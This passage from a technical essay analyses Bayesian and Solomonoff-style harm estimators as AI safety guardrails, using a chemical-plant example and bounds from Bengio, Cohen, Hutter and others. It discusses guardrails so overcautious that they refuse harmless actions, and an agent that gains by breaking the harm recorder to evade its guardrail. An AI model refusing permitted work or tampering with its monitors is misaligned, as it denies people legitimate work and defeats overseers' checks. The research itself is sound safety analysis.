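This is right as a claim about the ideal, because Putnam's theorem rules out any alternative, but it is much less useful for choosing between two designs. *Solomonoff induction* points out that any predictor one can build counts as an approximation of M for some choice of universal machine and limit on computation. This includes the plant's two-theory estimator, which approved the fatal dose. More computing brings a given approximation closer to the ideal in the limit, but every version along the way lacks the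 universality that made the ideal attractive. The chapter argues that this leaves little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. That is good advice for the plant, but it doesn't require a theory of universal machines.

Putnam thought that science escapes the problem because scientists propose theories. A method that keeps the first proposed theory that fits the data will settle on the true one if anybody proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that a Bayesian learner can do equally well by adding theories as people propose them. For every computable theory, some computable learner includes it, but no program can list every computable theory and nothing else. Neither method therefore covers all of them unless the proposals come from a source that no program can imitate. If the proposals come from a language model, which is a program, the learner and the language model together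 form one computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it.

### What time limits leave out

Several predictors cover fewer theories than M so that they can be computed. The simplest limits each program's length and its running time per forecast. Any theory whose program exceeds either limit gets a prior of zero.

A speed prior is gentler. It lowers a program's weight according to its running time without removing the program. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define one as

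$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p needs to write x. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length, so a program that takes a million steps loses about 20 bits.

Writing n bits takes at least n steps, so every program loses weight under the speed prior as the record grows, and the prior has no constant bound on excess loss like M's. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the data and needs n³ steps to write n bits, the speed prior's total loss after a million bits is at most about 1,060 bits, compared with 1,000 for M. But if the program needs 2ⁿ steps, the bound becomes 1,000 + n bits, which is no better than the loss from guessing by coin flip.

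Filan and colleagues prove that their speed prior learns every source whose probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of computing steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. The expected excess loss grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. Leike adds that the prior's forecasts almost weakly merge with such a source, which roughly means that they approach the true probabilities except on a fraction of predictions that shrinks to zero.

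In 1989, Vladimir Vovk instead fixed in advance a polynomial time limit and a limit on how much of a program each forecast may use.

| Predictor | Sources it provably learns | Sources without a guarantee | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal mixture | All computable sources | Incomputable sources | No program computes it |
| Speed prior of Filan and colleagues | Sources that a program can estimate in polynomial time | Slower sources | More than polynomial, at most doubly exponential |
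| Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) | Deterministic sequences that a program computes in polynomial time | Slower sequences, and random sources in general | More than polynomial, at most exponential |
| Vovk's predictor | Sources within the limits chosen in advance | Sources that need more time or more program bits | Polynomial |

None of the three computable predictors belongs to the class of sources that it learns, again because of Putnam's construction. If a program could compute the speed prior in polynomial time, a polynomial-time program could also generate the sequence that always contradicts the speed prior's predictions. The speed prior would then have to learn that sequence with only logarithmically many errors, but it errs at every step.

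A predictor without a guarantee can still succeed, because a slow source may have a fast approximation. The plant almost certainly has one. An exact simulation of the molecules in the two additives might take far too long for any of these predictors, but the rule that batches warm up when both additives are present takes almost no time to run and gives the same warning. The time limit does more harm when the slow part of the world has no fast approximation, which is the case when that part is another predictor.

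### Worlds that contain the predictor

Suppose the controller whose actions the estimator filters has its own copy of the estimator and can run it to see which actions will pass. To predict what this controller does, a theory has to reproduce the estimator's forecasts, so running the theory takes at least as long as running the estimator. The estimator therefore can't run the theory as one of its candidates, because it would have to finish a forecast before starting it. Such a theory can be short to write down and still be too slow to use.

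Such a theory is easy to write in natural language. One example is "a batch runs warm exactly when the estimator gives it less than an even chance of running warm." The estimator can't adopt this theory, because whichever outcome it forecasts, the other occurs.

Game theorists met this problem when studying players who learn about one another. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use, and players with such priors learn to predict each other. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who reason about the whole set. The set of all computable strategies does not contain them, because a player with a universal mixture over that set is incomputable. Two such players are therefore outside each other's hypothesis spaces.

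*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a solution that uses a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with a probability above a given number. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals that number, in which case it may answer at random. Consider a program that queries whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so yes would be wrong. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so no would be wrong. The consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time, which makes the program output 1 with a probability of exactly one half.

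The 2016 paper uses this device to construct a class of strategies that includes all computable ones and the best responses to beliefs about the class. It proves that agents using Thompson sampling come close to an equilibrium in unknown computable environments with several agents, meaning that no agent could gain much by changing its strategy. Kusum's 2026 work on universal prediction uses the same kind of oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) studies idealized agents that predict their own actions along with their observations and can form consistent predictions about one another. These results show that a predictor can coherently include itself and its peers among its theories. They don't give a computable way to build one, because reflective oracles are incomputable, though programs can approximate one in the limit.

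In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues handle part of the problem differently, by treating publishing a forecast as an intervention. The Predictor answers questions of the form "what is the probability of an accident if the system publishes the figure q?" Each such question has a definite answer, and ordinary code then looks for a value of q that is still correct once published.

There may be no figure that is accurate once published. Suppose the operators dose the additives only if the published risk is at most 5 percent. The three-theory estimator puts the risk at 21 percent if they dose and 1 percent if they don't. Publishing any figure up to 5 percent leads to a risk of 21 percent, and publishing any higher figure leads to a risk of 1 percent, so no published figure matches the resulting risk. The paper proposes releasing a figure that approximately minimizes the mismatch.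 Here that is a figure just above 5 percent, which is about four points too high and leads the operators not to dose.

This handles reactions to the published number. A controller that runs its own copy of the estimator is still difficult to predict, because the system doesn't publish the copy's forecasts.

### The Church–Turing argument for realizability

The 2026 paper uses the Church–Turing thesis to support its realizability requirement. This support falls short in several ways, and the example of Newtonian mechanics showed that it is not enough.

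Realizability requires that some program generates the true probabilities. This is a claim about nature, whereas the Church–Turing thesis is about methods of calculation. *Solomonoff induction* notes that the physical version of the thesis, which does make a claim about nature, is hard to evaluate. It quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The computability of known models is weak evidence that nature is computable, because scientists keep the models they can calculate with.

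The definition of a correct model also demands exact equality with the true distribution. In the paper's causal models, a finite number of fair random bits feeds into each variable. If a variable has finitely many ancestors, the probability of each of its values must therefore be a whole number divided by a power of two. One tenth is not such a number, so these models cannot exactly express even the no-fault theory, under which one batch in ten runs warm. The requirement fails here even though rounding to twenty binary digits would change the rate by less than 0.000001, which would make no practical difference to the plant.

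Equality must also hold for every variable in the model, including the system's own deployed predictions. A correct model therefore has to describe the Predictor and the code around it. Both are programs, so a model can describe them, but a model that reproduces their forecasts takes at least as long to run as the Predictor does. Even if the requirement holds, the Predictor can't fully evaluate the true theory.

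Putnam's construction also applies to the training target. The paper's prior gives every causal model a positive probability, and for any computable sequence of warm and normal batches, some causal model produces it with certainty. No program can compute a prior that covers all of these models. No general method exists for calculating the paper's prior, which is the posterior before any data, so the paper's description of the posterior as "intractable" is too weak, because it suggests a calculation that merely takes too long. A network can still be accurate in practice. The Predictor answers questions of limited length to a fixed number of digits, so the right answers form a finite table, and for any finite table there is a program that prints it. But there is no general procedure for finding that table or for checking how close the network has come to it.

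It would be easier to defend a weaker requirement, that some program in the space assigns probabilities close to the true ones, because the record of science supports it. The bound for nearby theories from the previous section would then limit the posterior's total loss on the observations it learns from. The paper's safety theorem would be unaffected, because it measures harm by the posterior rather than by the true distribution. The exact requirement matters for the separate question of whether the posterior's 1 percent risk estimate for a proposed dose is near the true risk.

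## What a tiny prior on the truth does to a bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* turns Bengio's argument, that an action is safe if no plausible theory predicts harm from it, into numerical limits on the true risk. Averaging over theories gives no such limit, because the wrong theories can have more total weight than the true one, so the paper relies on the theories that predict the most harm. Deciding which theories to take into account is difficult when there are infinitely many and some are far more plausible than others. In the paper's theorems, this choice depends on the prior of the true theory, P(τ\*).

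### Independent observations

The easiest case is a fixed source that produces each observation independently of the others. If the true theory has a prior above zero, its posterior then converges to 1 with probability one, so from some point on it has the highest posterior of all. (This assumes that no two theories predict the same observations, which excludes pairs that differ only in whether they count actual harm or recorded harm.)

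The paper's bound uses a "cautious" theory, the one with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one, because its product is at least as large and its posterior is no larger.

Suppose again that the reaction theory takes 20 more bits to describe than the sticking valve. If every batch is warm, the valve theory has the largest product through the fourteenth batch, and the cautious estimate for dosing both additives is 1 percent, although the true risk is 50 percent. At the fifteenth batch the reaction theory overtakes it and the estimate jumps to 50 percent. The proposition guarantees that the bound eventually holds for good, but it doesn't give the time, and an operator can't tell from the data whether that time has come.

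A long description gives the true theory a small prior, which only delays the bound. If batches run warm 80 percent of the time, the reaction theory gains about 0.48 bits on the valve theory per batch, so it makes up a 20-bit handicap in about 41 batches. A 300-bit handicap takes about 620 batches, or two months at ten batches a day. Each extra bit adds about two batches, a delay most plants could tolerate.

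### A floor under the truth's posterior

The paper concedes that independence is unrealistic. At the plant, what happens in one batch depends on what the operators and the controller did before it. Without independence the posterior of the true theory may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(\tau^*\mid D_t) \;\ge\; \delta\,P(\tau^*) \quad\text{at every time } t,$$

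where D_t is the data up to time t. If the reaction theory has a prior of 1 percent and δ is 0.1, there is at least a 90 percent chance that its posterior never drops below 0.1 percent.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the posterior, 1/P(τ\*|D), which does not rise on average when the data come from the true theory. Suppose the reaction theory is true, and it and the valve theory each start at 50 percent, so the reciprocal is 2. A warm batch has a probability of 0.8. It raises the reaction theory to two thirds and lowers the reciprocal to 1.5. A normal batch lowers the theory to one quarter and raises the reciprocal to 4. The average is still 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever growing tenfold. The paper compares the reciprocal to a share price. If the price grew tenfold more often than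 that, people could make money on average by buying at the start and selling at ten times the price.

No better floor exists in general. The paper constructs a case with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. The false theory predicts a 1 with certainty, while the true theory gives it probability δ. If the 1 appears, which happens with probability δ, the true theory's probability falls from a prior of 1 percent to about 0.1 percent (for δ = 0.1). It stays there because no later observation favors either theory.

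### Dividing by the prior

The floor leads directly to a bound on harm. The true theory's product of posterior and predicted harm can't exceed the largest such product in the space. Dividing by the true theory's posterior, which is probably at least δP(τ\*), gives

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\tau^*,D) \;\le\; \frac{\sup_{\tau} P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid\tau,D)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}.$$

In the three-theory plant, the largest product is about 0.21, δ is 0.1 and the true theory's prior is 0.01. The bound is 0.21/(0.1 × 0.01), or about 210, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

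The bound wouldn't clear a safe action either. Suppose the leading theory has 90 percent of the posterior and predicts the plant's ordinary 1 percent risk. For the bound to give a limit of 5 percent, the true theory would need a prior of at least 1.8, which is impossible. With a 300-bit true theory, whose prior is 2⁻³⁰⁰ or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, the same limit would require every theory's posterior times its predicted risk to be below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹³. The paper calls this its weak bound and notes that the limit can be far above 1.

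### The candidate set

A stronger bound avoids the division. Its estimator ranks the theories by posterior and makes a theory a candidate if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm that any candidate predicts.

After three warm batches, the sticking-valve theory has a probability of 51.3 percent, the reaction theory 41.5 percent and the no-fault theory 7.2 percent. If α is 0.5, the reaction theory needs 46.4 percent, half of the 92.8 percent that it and the valve theory have together, so it is excluded. That leaves only the valve theory, and the estimate is 1 percent. If α is 0.1, the reaction theory needs only 9.3 percent, so it is admitted and the estimate is 50 percent.

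If α is below δP(τ\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at all times, because the floor keeps its posterior above α and the combined posterior it is compared with can't exceed 1. The highest harm predicted by any theory in the set is then at least the true harm, for every action at every moment. This is a strong guarantee, and α is its only adjustable setting.

The paper also gives an inequality that limits the size of the set. Each admitted theory makes up at least a share α of the running total, so it multiplies that total by at least 1/(1 − α). If the leading theory has posterior p and the set has N members, then

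$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big)^{N-1} p \;\le\; 1.$$

With δ = 0.1, the numbers for a small space and for a length prior are as follows.

| | 1,024 equally likely theories | True theory of 300 bits under a length prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of the true theory | about 10⁻³ | about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ |
| α must be below | about 10⁻⁴ | about 5 × 10⁻⁹² |
| Largest possible set if the leader has 50% | all 1,024 | about 10⁹¹ |
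| Largest possible set if the leader has 99% | about 100 | about 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

In the small space, the inequality doesn't guarantee that the set excludes even one theory until the leading theory has more than 90 percent of the posterior probability. For the 300-bit theory, the inequality allows the set to contain an astronomical number of candidates even when the leading theory has almost all of the posterior probability.

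These are upper limits, and the set might be much smaller. Under a length prior, though, members are easy to find. For example, adding the clause "painting the door bursts the tank" to a leading theory with half the posterior lengthens it by 264 bits, at eight bits per character. Nobody at the plant has ever painted the door, so the two theories predict the record equally well and the longer one keeps a posterior of about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰. That is far above the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁹², so the longer theory is a candidate, and the estimator forbids painting the door.

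The same holds for any untried action whose name has at most 21 characters. "Dosing both additives" has exactly 21. The estimator would therefore block the dangerous dose, but for the same reason that it blocks the paint, so its refusal would not be evidence about the chemistry.

Bengio expected in 2024 that the set of plausible theories would generally shrink exponentially as data accumulate. The set of plausible theories about warm batches does shrink this way, but data about batches don't rule out theories about doors. The oracle paper lists overcaution as its first open problem, because some simple theories will fit any amount of data and still rate harmless actions as harmful.

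These candidates are also hard to find. According to the paper, approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior. A sampler that draws theories in proportion to their posterior would need about 10⁸⁰ draws to find the painted door, and more for the additives. A real estimator would therefore approve both, and the guarantee would not apply to it.

A similar objection concerns the definition of harm. A space of all possible definitions contains the right one, so an estimator that refuses whenever any definition counts the outcome as harmful is safe. It also refuses everything, because every action's outcome is harmful under some definition. To be useful, it has to discount most definitions, and then its safety depends on not discounting the right one, which a larger space doesn't help with. An operator whose estimator refuses harmless requests, such as painting a door, will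 also be tempted to raise α until the estimator becomes useful, but the guarantee lapses as soon as α exceeds δP(τ\*).

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 avoids this paralysis by using the posterior average rather than the worst candidate. A theory with a posterior of 10⁻⁸⁰ adds almost nothing to the average, so the guardrail allows painting the door. But it no longer bounds the true risk, and the 2026 theorem doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

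### The exploding bandit

The oracle paper compares these guardrails in a simulated bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten arms and gets a random reward. Each arm has ten visible features that are either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten bits determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of such features it has, and the actual reward varies around that average with a variance of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, which makes explosions more likely. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

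The theories are the 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start. At every step, a guardrail estimates the chance of an explosion for each arm and forbids the arms whose estimate exceeds a limit C. If it forbids all ten, the episode ends. The paper ran 10,000 episodes and varied both C and α.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true theory ("cheating") | Near zero for small C, many at C = 0.1 | Serves as the comparison |
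| Posterior average | None for small C, many for larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Candidate set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it forbids almost every arm |
| Candidate set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes more | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes lower |
| Candidate set, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early explosions cut it at C = 0.1 |
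| Cautious theory from the bound for independent data | Few | Low |

Even the guardrail that uses the true probabilities of harm fails at C = 0.1, because a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion. The plant's limit of 5 percent per action would likewise allow a 72 percent chance of an accident over 25 actions, even if every estimate were exact.

The set-up lets us calculate how cautious the strict version is. The paper sets E to the average payoff of the best arm, about 4.1. Before the first step, every list is equally probable, so for α below 1/1,024 the candidate set contains all of them, including the list in which every feature adds to the payoff. Under that list, an arm with three features has a 14 percent chance of exploding, and arms with more features have a higher chance. At C = 0.1 the guardrail therefore forbids every arm with three or more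 features, which is about 95 percent of arms. In about 57 percent of episodes it forbids all ten arms, and the agent never makes a move.

The paper also measured how often the highest harm in the candidate set is at least the true harm, using an agent that picked arms at random. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(τ\*), here 1 − 1,024α, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger α, the measured frequency was well above this guarantee. But for arms with a true risk of 50 percent, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The high overall frequency came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters less.

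The conditions of this experiment favor the method. The space is finite, the prior is uniform, the agent can compute the posterior exactly, and the truth is always one of the 1,024 theories. The prior of the truth is also known, so one can set α as the theorem requires. The experiment shows that a guardrail with a valid guarantee can be nearly useless even with only 1,024 theories. It does not test the universal case, because a space of all programs offers none of these advantages.

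### Restarting from the current posterior

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a safety bound with the same kind of factor but consider it less of a problem than it seems. They suggest letting a trusted mentor act for the first N steps and then using the posterior at that point as the new prior, so that the prior on the truth "could practically be made quite large".

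This is mathematically valid because the floor holds from any starting time. If the reaction theory started with a prior of 2⁻³⁰⁰ and its posterior has reached 30 percent after a few months of batches, then α only has to be below 3 percent from now on. The candidate set is then small again, so the door can be painted.

But the operator would have to know that the true theory has reached 30 percent, and the estimator gives only the posterior of each theory, without identifying the true one. If one theory has 99.9 percent, the truth may be that theory or one of the many that share the remaining 0.1 percent, so an operator who sets α for the leading theory is assuming that it is true. The operator could reasonably accept the 0.1 percent posterior probability that the leading theory is wrong, but the guarantee would then hold only if the prior was sensible, rather than whatever the truth is.

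Restarting also helps least with the hazards that matter most. Data raise the posterior of the truth by refuting its rivals. If the true theory is the leading one plus a 296-bit clause about a dose that nobody has tried, the data can't distinguish them. After ten years of batches, the true theory still has only 2⁻²⁹⁶ times the leader's posterior, and restarting leaves α about where it was. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) makes the same suggestion for a related system and describes a slow case. If many theories each disagree with the truth at only one moment, the data exclude them one at a time and the posterior of the truth hardly grows, whereas it nearly doubles at each step if half of the theories confidently predict something else every time.

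### Convergence to the closest theory

If the truth is absent from the space, the lower bound on its posterior is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition. For independent observations, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives a fallback result that the posterior converges to the theories with the smallest relative entropy from the truth, meaning those that lose the fewest bits per observation on average.

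A theory can be close to the truth in this sense and still be badly wrong about harm, because the average weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose the plant doses both additives in one batch per million, those batches have a 50 percent chance of a burst, and 80 percent of all batches run warm. Theory A has the right rate of warm batches but puts the risk of a burst after dosing both additives at the ordinary 1 percent. Theory B has the right risk for that dose but puts the rate of warm batches at 79 percent. Theory A loses about 0.0000023 bits per batch and theory B about 0.00044, so theory B is roughly 190 times farther from the truth. The posterior therefore converges to theory A, and the estimator approves the dose.

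If several theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle, as Demski and Garrabrant warned. The oracle paper's example has a fair coin and two theories, which we can take to be that heads come up 60 percent or 40 percent of the time. Each surplus head over tails multiplies the odds in favor of the 60 percent theory by 1.5. After 10,000 flips a surplus of 100 heads is ordinary, and it makes that theory about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as probable as its rival. Later the odds reverse, and with probability one they keep reversing forever. If only one of the theories predicts harm from an action, the estimator will keep switching between confidently predicting harm and confidently predicting none.

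The paper gives no such fallback for dependent observations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also don't analyze hypothesis spaces that are only approximately correct, although they think it plausible that their system would rarely cause a bad event if the closest theory in its space rarely does.

### Asking a mentor

An estimator that refuses too much is less of a problem if someone else can act in its place. The oracle paper suggests that a mentor, such as an experienced chemist, might limit overcaution by deciding whenever the system is unsure.

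Cohen and Hutter designed an agent of this kind. It collects the most probable models of the world until together they cover a fraction β of the posterior, and it picks the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. If every plan might lead to zero reward, the mentor chooses instead. The agent also defers at times when the mentor might do much better. With probability one, it eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and its chance of deferring goes to zero.

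Their safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognize quickly enough, and nobody has to specify E in advance. The agent's space contains a model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. As long as E has never happened, the data can't tell this model from the true one. If it is among the models that the agent considers, the agent won't cause E itself. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

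$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where w(μ_E) is the prior of that model. If the model takes 300 bits and the designers accept a 10 percent chance of failure, 1 − β must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁹², the same number as before. The mentor doesn't remove the tiny prior from the bound, but the agent can now ask when it would otherwise have had to refuse. The theorem gives no limit on how long the frequent asking lasts.

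Cohen and colleagues do give a limit, for a system that imitates a demonstrator. It keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and a candidate set defined by α, which the oracle paper later adapted for harm. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any candidate gives it, and it asks the demonstrator with whatever probability is left over. Suppose one candidate gives opening the valve a probability of 10 percent and another gives it 60. The imitator opens the valve with a probability of 10 percent, leaves it shut with 40 percent, and asks with the remaining 50. If θ_t is its probability of asking at step t, then

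$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big] \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where |A| is the number of available actions and w is the prior of the correct model of the demonstrator. The sum is finite, so asking becomes rare. But α must be below w for the imitator to be reliable, so the limit grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. With two actions, 1,024 equally likely models and α = 9 × 10⁻⁵, it is about 7 × 10¹⁶. With a 300-bit demonstrator and α just below 5 × 10⁻⁹², it is more than 10³⁶⁵. The paper calls this dependence disappointing and doesn't know whether a better rate is possible. It also offers no general way to estimate w, which one needs in order to choose α.

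The imitator can do far better than the bound. In the paper's toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, and the imitator has about half a million models of that agent. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client quit. The models recommend different things on ordinary days, so ordinary data separate them quickly.

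In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post announcing the imitation paper, a commenter described a much slower case with N models and N decisions. At each decision, either one model that is wrong elsewhere disagrees with the majority, or all the wrong models agree on a catastrophic choice. Nobody knows in advance which decision is the dangerous one, so the system has to ask at all N, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. One of the paper's authors agreed but considered the case far-fetched, because real data would rule out at least half of the wrong models at each early step. The author argued that this leaves the ratio between the prior of models that behave well until a chosen moment and the prior of the correct one. The commenter thought this ratio might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

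A recent design handles a small prior on the truth much better. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give an agent rewards between 0 and 1 but let it consider possible a reward as low as −L, for some large number L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer, so that it can learn from the mentor. The expected number of handovers for safety is at most

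$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where w is the prior of the true environment and γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. For a 300-bit environment, the logarithm is only 208.

L also grows exponentially with description length. The agent is guaranteed not to be the first to trigger an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. If the program takes 40 bits, L must be about 10¹² even without the constant, and with γ = 0.99 the limit on handovers is about 2 × 10¹⁶. This is still an improvement, since describing one hazard takes far fewer bits than describing a whole world, but it would not help much with the 296-bit clause about the additives. The agent also relies on an incomputable universal prior, and it treats good and bad novelty alike, so it cannot take some harmless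 actions unless a mentor takes them first.

A mentor provides safety only against events that the mentor avoids. If the chemist doesn't know about the reaction and doses the tank with both additives, the tank bursts even though all these guarantees hold.

How much a mentor can help also depends on what there is to learn. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the rate of asking and the gap between the algorithm's performance and the mentor's both go to zero. Learnable here means that there is a limit on the mistakes a learner makes on any sequence of cases. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim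 and colleagues, 2025) extends this to environments where some actions can't be undone, for an agent that can transfer what it learns between similar situations.

The class of all programs is not learnable in this sense, because for any finite list of answers some program gives exactly those answers. A learner that considers every program can therefore never infer the mentor's next decision from past decisions alone. It needs a prior that favors some programs over others, and the number of questions it asks then depends on how much weight that prior gives to the right program.

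## Theories that fit the same data and disagree about harm

A prior that favors some programs over others does little damage if the data later correct its mistakes. Bayes' rule shows when they can. For two theories A and B,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

If A and B give the same probability to everything in the record D, the last fraction equals 1, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors, however long the record grows.

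Suppose the plant's estimator has already inferred that traces of the two additives react. Two versions of this explanation still fit the data. In the leveling-off version, the reaction stops adding heat beyond a certain amount, so the full dose carries the ordinary 1 percent risk. In the runaway version, the heat speeds up the reaction, and the full dose bursts the tank half the time. Under both versions, a batch with traces of both additives has an 80 percent chance of running warm. The plant has only mixed traces, so a million batches would not change the ratio of the two versions' probabilities.

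The runaway version is the true one, and it needs an extra clause about heat. If the clause takes three bits, the runaway version gets one ninth of the posterior, the average risk is 6.4 percent, and the estimator rejects the dose. If the clause takes four bits, the runaway version gets one seventeenth, the average risk is 3.9 percent, and the estimator approves the dose. In both cases the hypothesis space contains the truth and the arithmetic is exact, but the decision depends on how compactly the estimator's language can express the clause.

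A designer can exclude some pairs like this. Bengio and colleagues assume that the laws of nature don't change over time, so they require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable. This rules out a theory in which the additives mix harmlessly until next Tuesday and explode afterwards. It doesn't rule out either version of the reaction, because each is a single unchanging rule that takes the amount of additive as an input. Two such rules can agree on every amount the plant has used and differ on larger ones. The paper also requires the data to become informative, in the limit, about everything observable. That includes the result of a full dose, but the estimate is needed before anyone has observed it.

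### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* describes two theories that disagree about harm. The learner sees a binary variable H, which is 1 when harm has occurred under one theory and 1 when the recording process has registered harm under the other. As long as recording works, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data can't change the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

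At the plant, an alarm on the tank writes "leak" or "no leak" in a log after each batch. Suppose the occurrence theory starts four times as probable as the recording theory. After ten years with a working alarm, it is still four times as probable. Then the alarm's cable corrodes, and a maintenance note mentions it. When the tank next leaks, the other instruments make a leak 95 percent certain, but the log reads "no leak". The occurrence theory gave that entry a probability of 5 percent. The recording theory gave it 100 percent, because a dead alarm never registers a leak. Each unlogged leak like this therefore divides the ratio of the occurrence theory's probability to the recording theory's by twenty.

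The last column below is the estimator's average risk for the full dose while the alarm is dead, assuming the estimator has learned that the dose bursts the tank half the time.

| Point in the record | Occurrence theory against recording theory | Estimated risk of the full dose |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years with a working alarm | 4 to 1 | 40% |
| After one unlogged leak | 1 to 5 | 8.3% |
| After two | 1 to 100 | 0.5% |
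| After three | 1 to 2,000 | 0.025% |

The final figure very accurately predicts what the log will show, but it is useless for predicting whether the tank will burst.

The oracle paper warns that the occurrence theory won't naturally prevail even if every record is correct, because such records favor neither theory. It also considers an agent that gains from breaking the recorder. If the record is wrong in some hard-to-reach state of the world, an agent whose actions the guardrail blocks can try to bring about that state.

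The paper's defense is the candidate set with its threshold α. If α is small enough, the set very probably contains both theories for as long as recording works, and the guardrail uses whichever predicts more harm. If the occurrence theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first act of tampering, so the ratio never starts to fall. This is a sensible design against deliberate attacks, but a cable can also corrode on its own. With α at 0.1, the occurrence theory drops out of the plant's candidate set at the second unlogged leak.

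In this example the occurrence theory loses because it treats the log as infallible. A better theory would distinguish the leak from the log entry and include the rule that a dead alarm logs nothing. It would predict the same log as the recording theory, before and after the cable fails, so the log could never change their relative probability. The two theories would differ only on whether the leak or the log entry counts as harm. Only the prior or a separate definition of harm can settle that, because no instrument reading bears on it.

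The Scientist AI design draws a similar distinction inside the training data. It records an operator's report as a communication act, meaning that someone claimed there was no leak. Whether there was a leak remains a hidden variable whose probability the Predictor estimates. But measurements enter as facts, which the formal model assumes are true. An alarm log would naturally count as a measurement, so a false "no leak" entry would be treated as true. The engineers could avoid this by recording "the alarm showed no leak", which is true even with a broken cable. Bengio and colleagues concede that such mistakes will sometimes happen and recommend data-quality checks and more abstention. They expect hidden variables to keep their intended meaning mainly because a divergent meaning would lengthen the theory and compress the evidence less well. If the divergent meaning fits every record equally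 well, then here too only the prior counts against it, by penalizing the extra length.

### One error that uses up the whole allowance

The bound on the mixture's total excess loss is weak protection against such pairs, because the whole total can fall on a single forecast.

Suppose the clause about heat takes 40 bits, and the leveling-off version rules out a burst entirely instead of giving it 1 percent. For an estimator with only these two theories, the allowance is 40 bits. Over ten years of ordinary batches, its forecasts are as good as the true theory's, so it uses none of the allowance. Then the controller proposes the full dose, and the estimator gives a burst a probability of about one in two trillion. If the tank bursts, the estimator loses 41 bits, while the true theory would have lost 1. The burst also refutes the leveling-off version, so the estimator is right about full doses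 from then on. Its total excess loss is 40 bits, exactly what the theorem allows, and the average over 36,500 batches is about a thousandth of a bit.

A less dogmatic rival spreads the loss over several accidents. If the leveling-off version assigns a burst the ordinary 1 percent probability, each burst shifts the odds 5.6 bits toward the truth, and each dose that goes well shifts them about 1 bit back. The estimator then approves about sixteen full doses, about eight of which burst the tank, before its estimate of the risk passes 5 percent. Sixteen trials in a one-liter flask would provide the same evidence and destroy about eight flasks instead, if both versions make the same predictions for a flask as for the tank.

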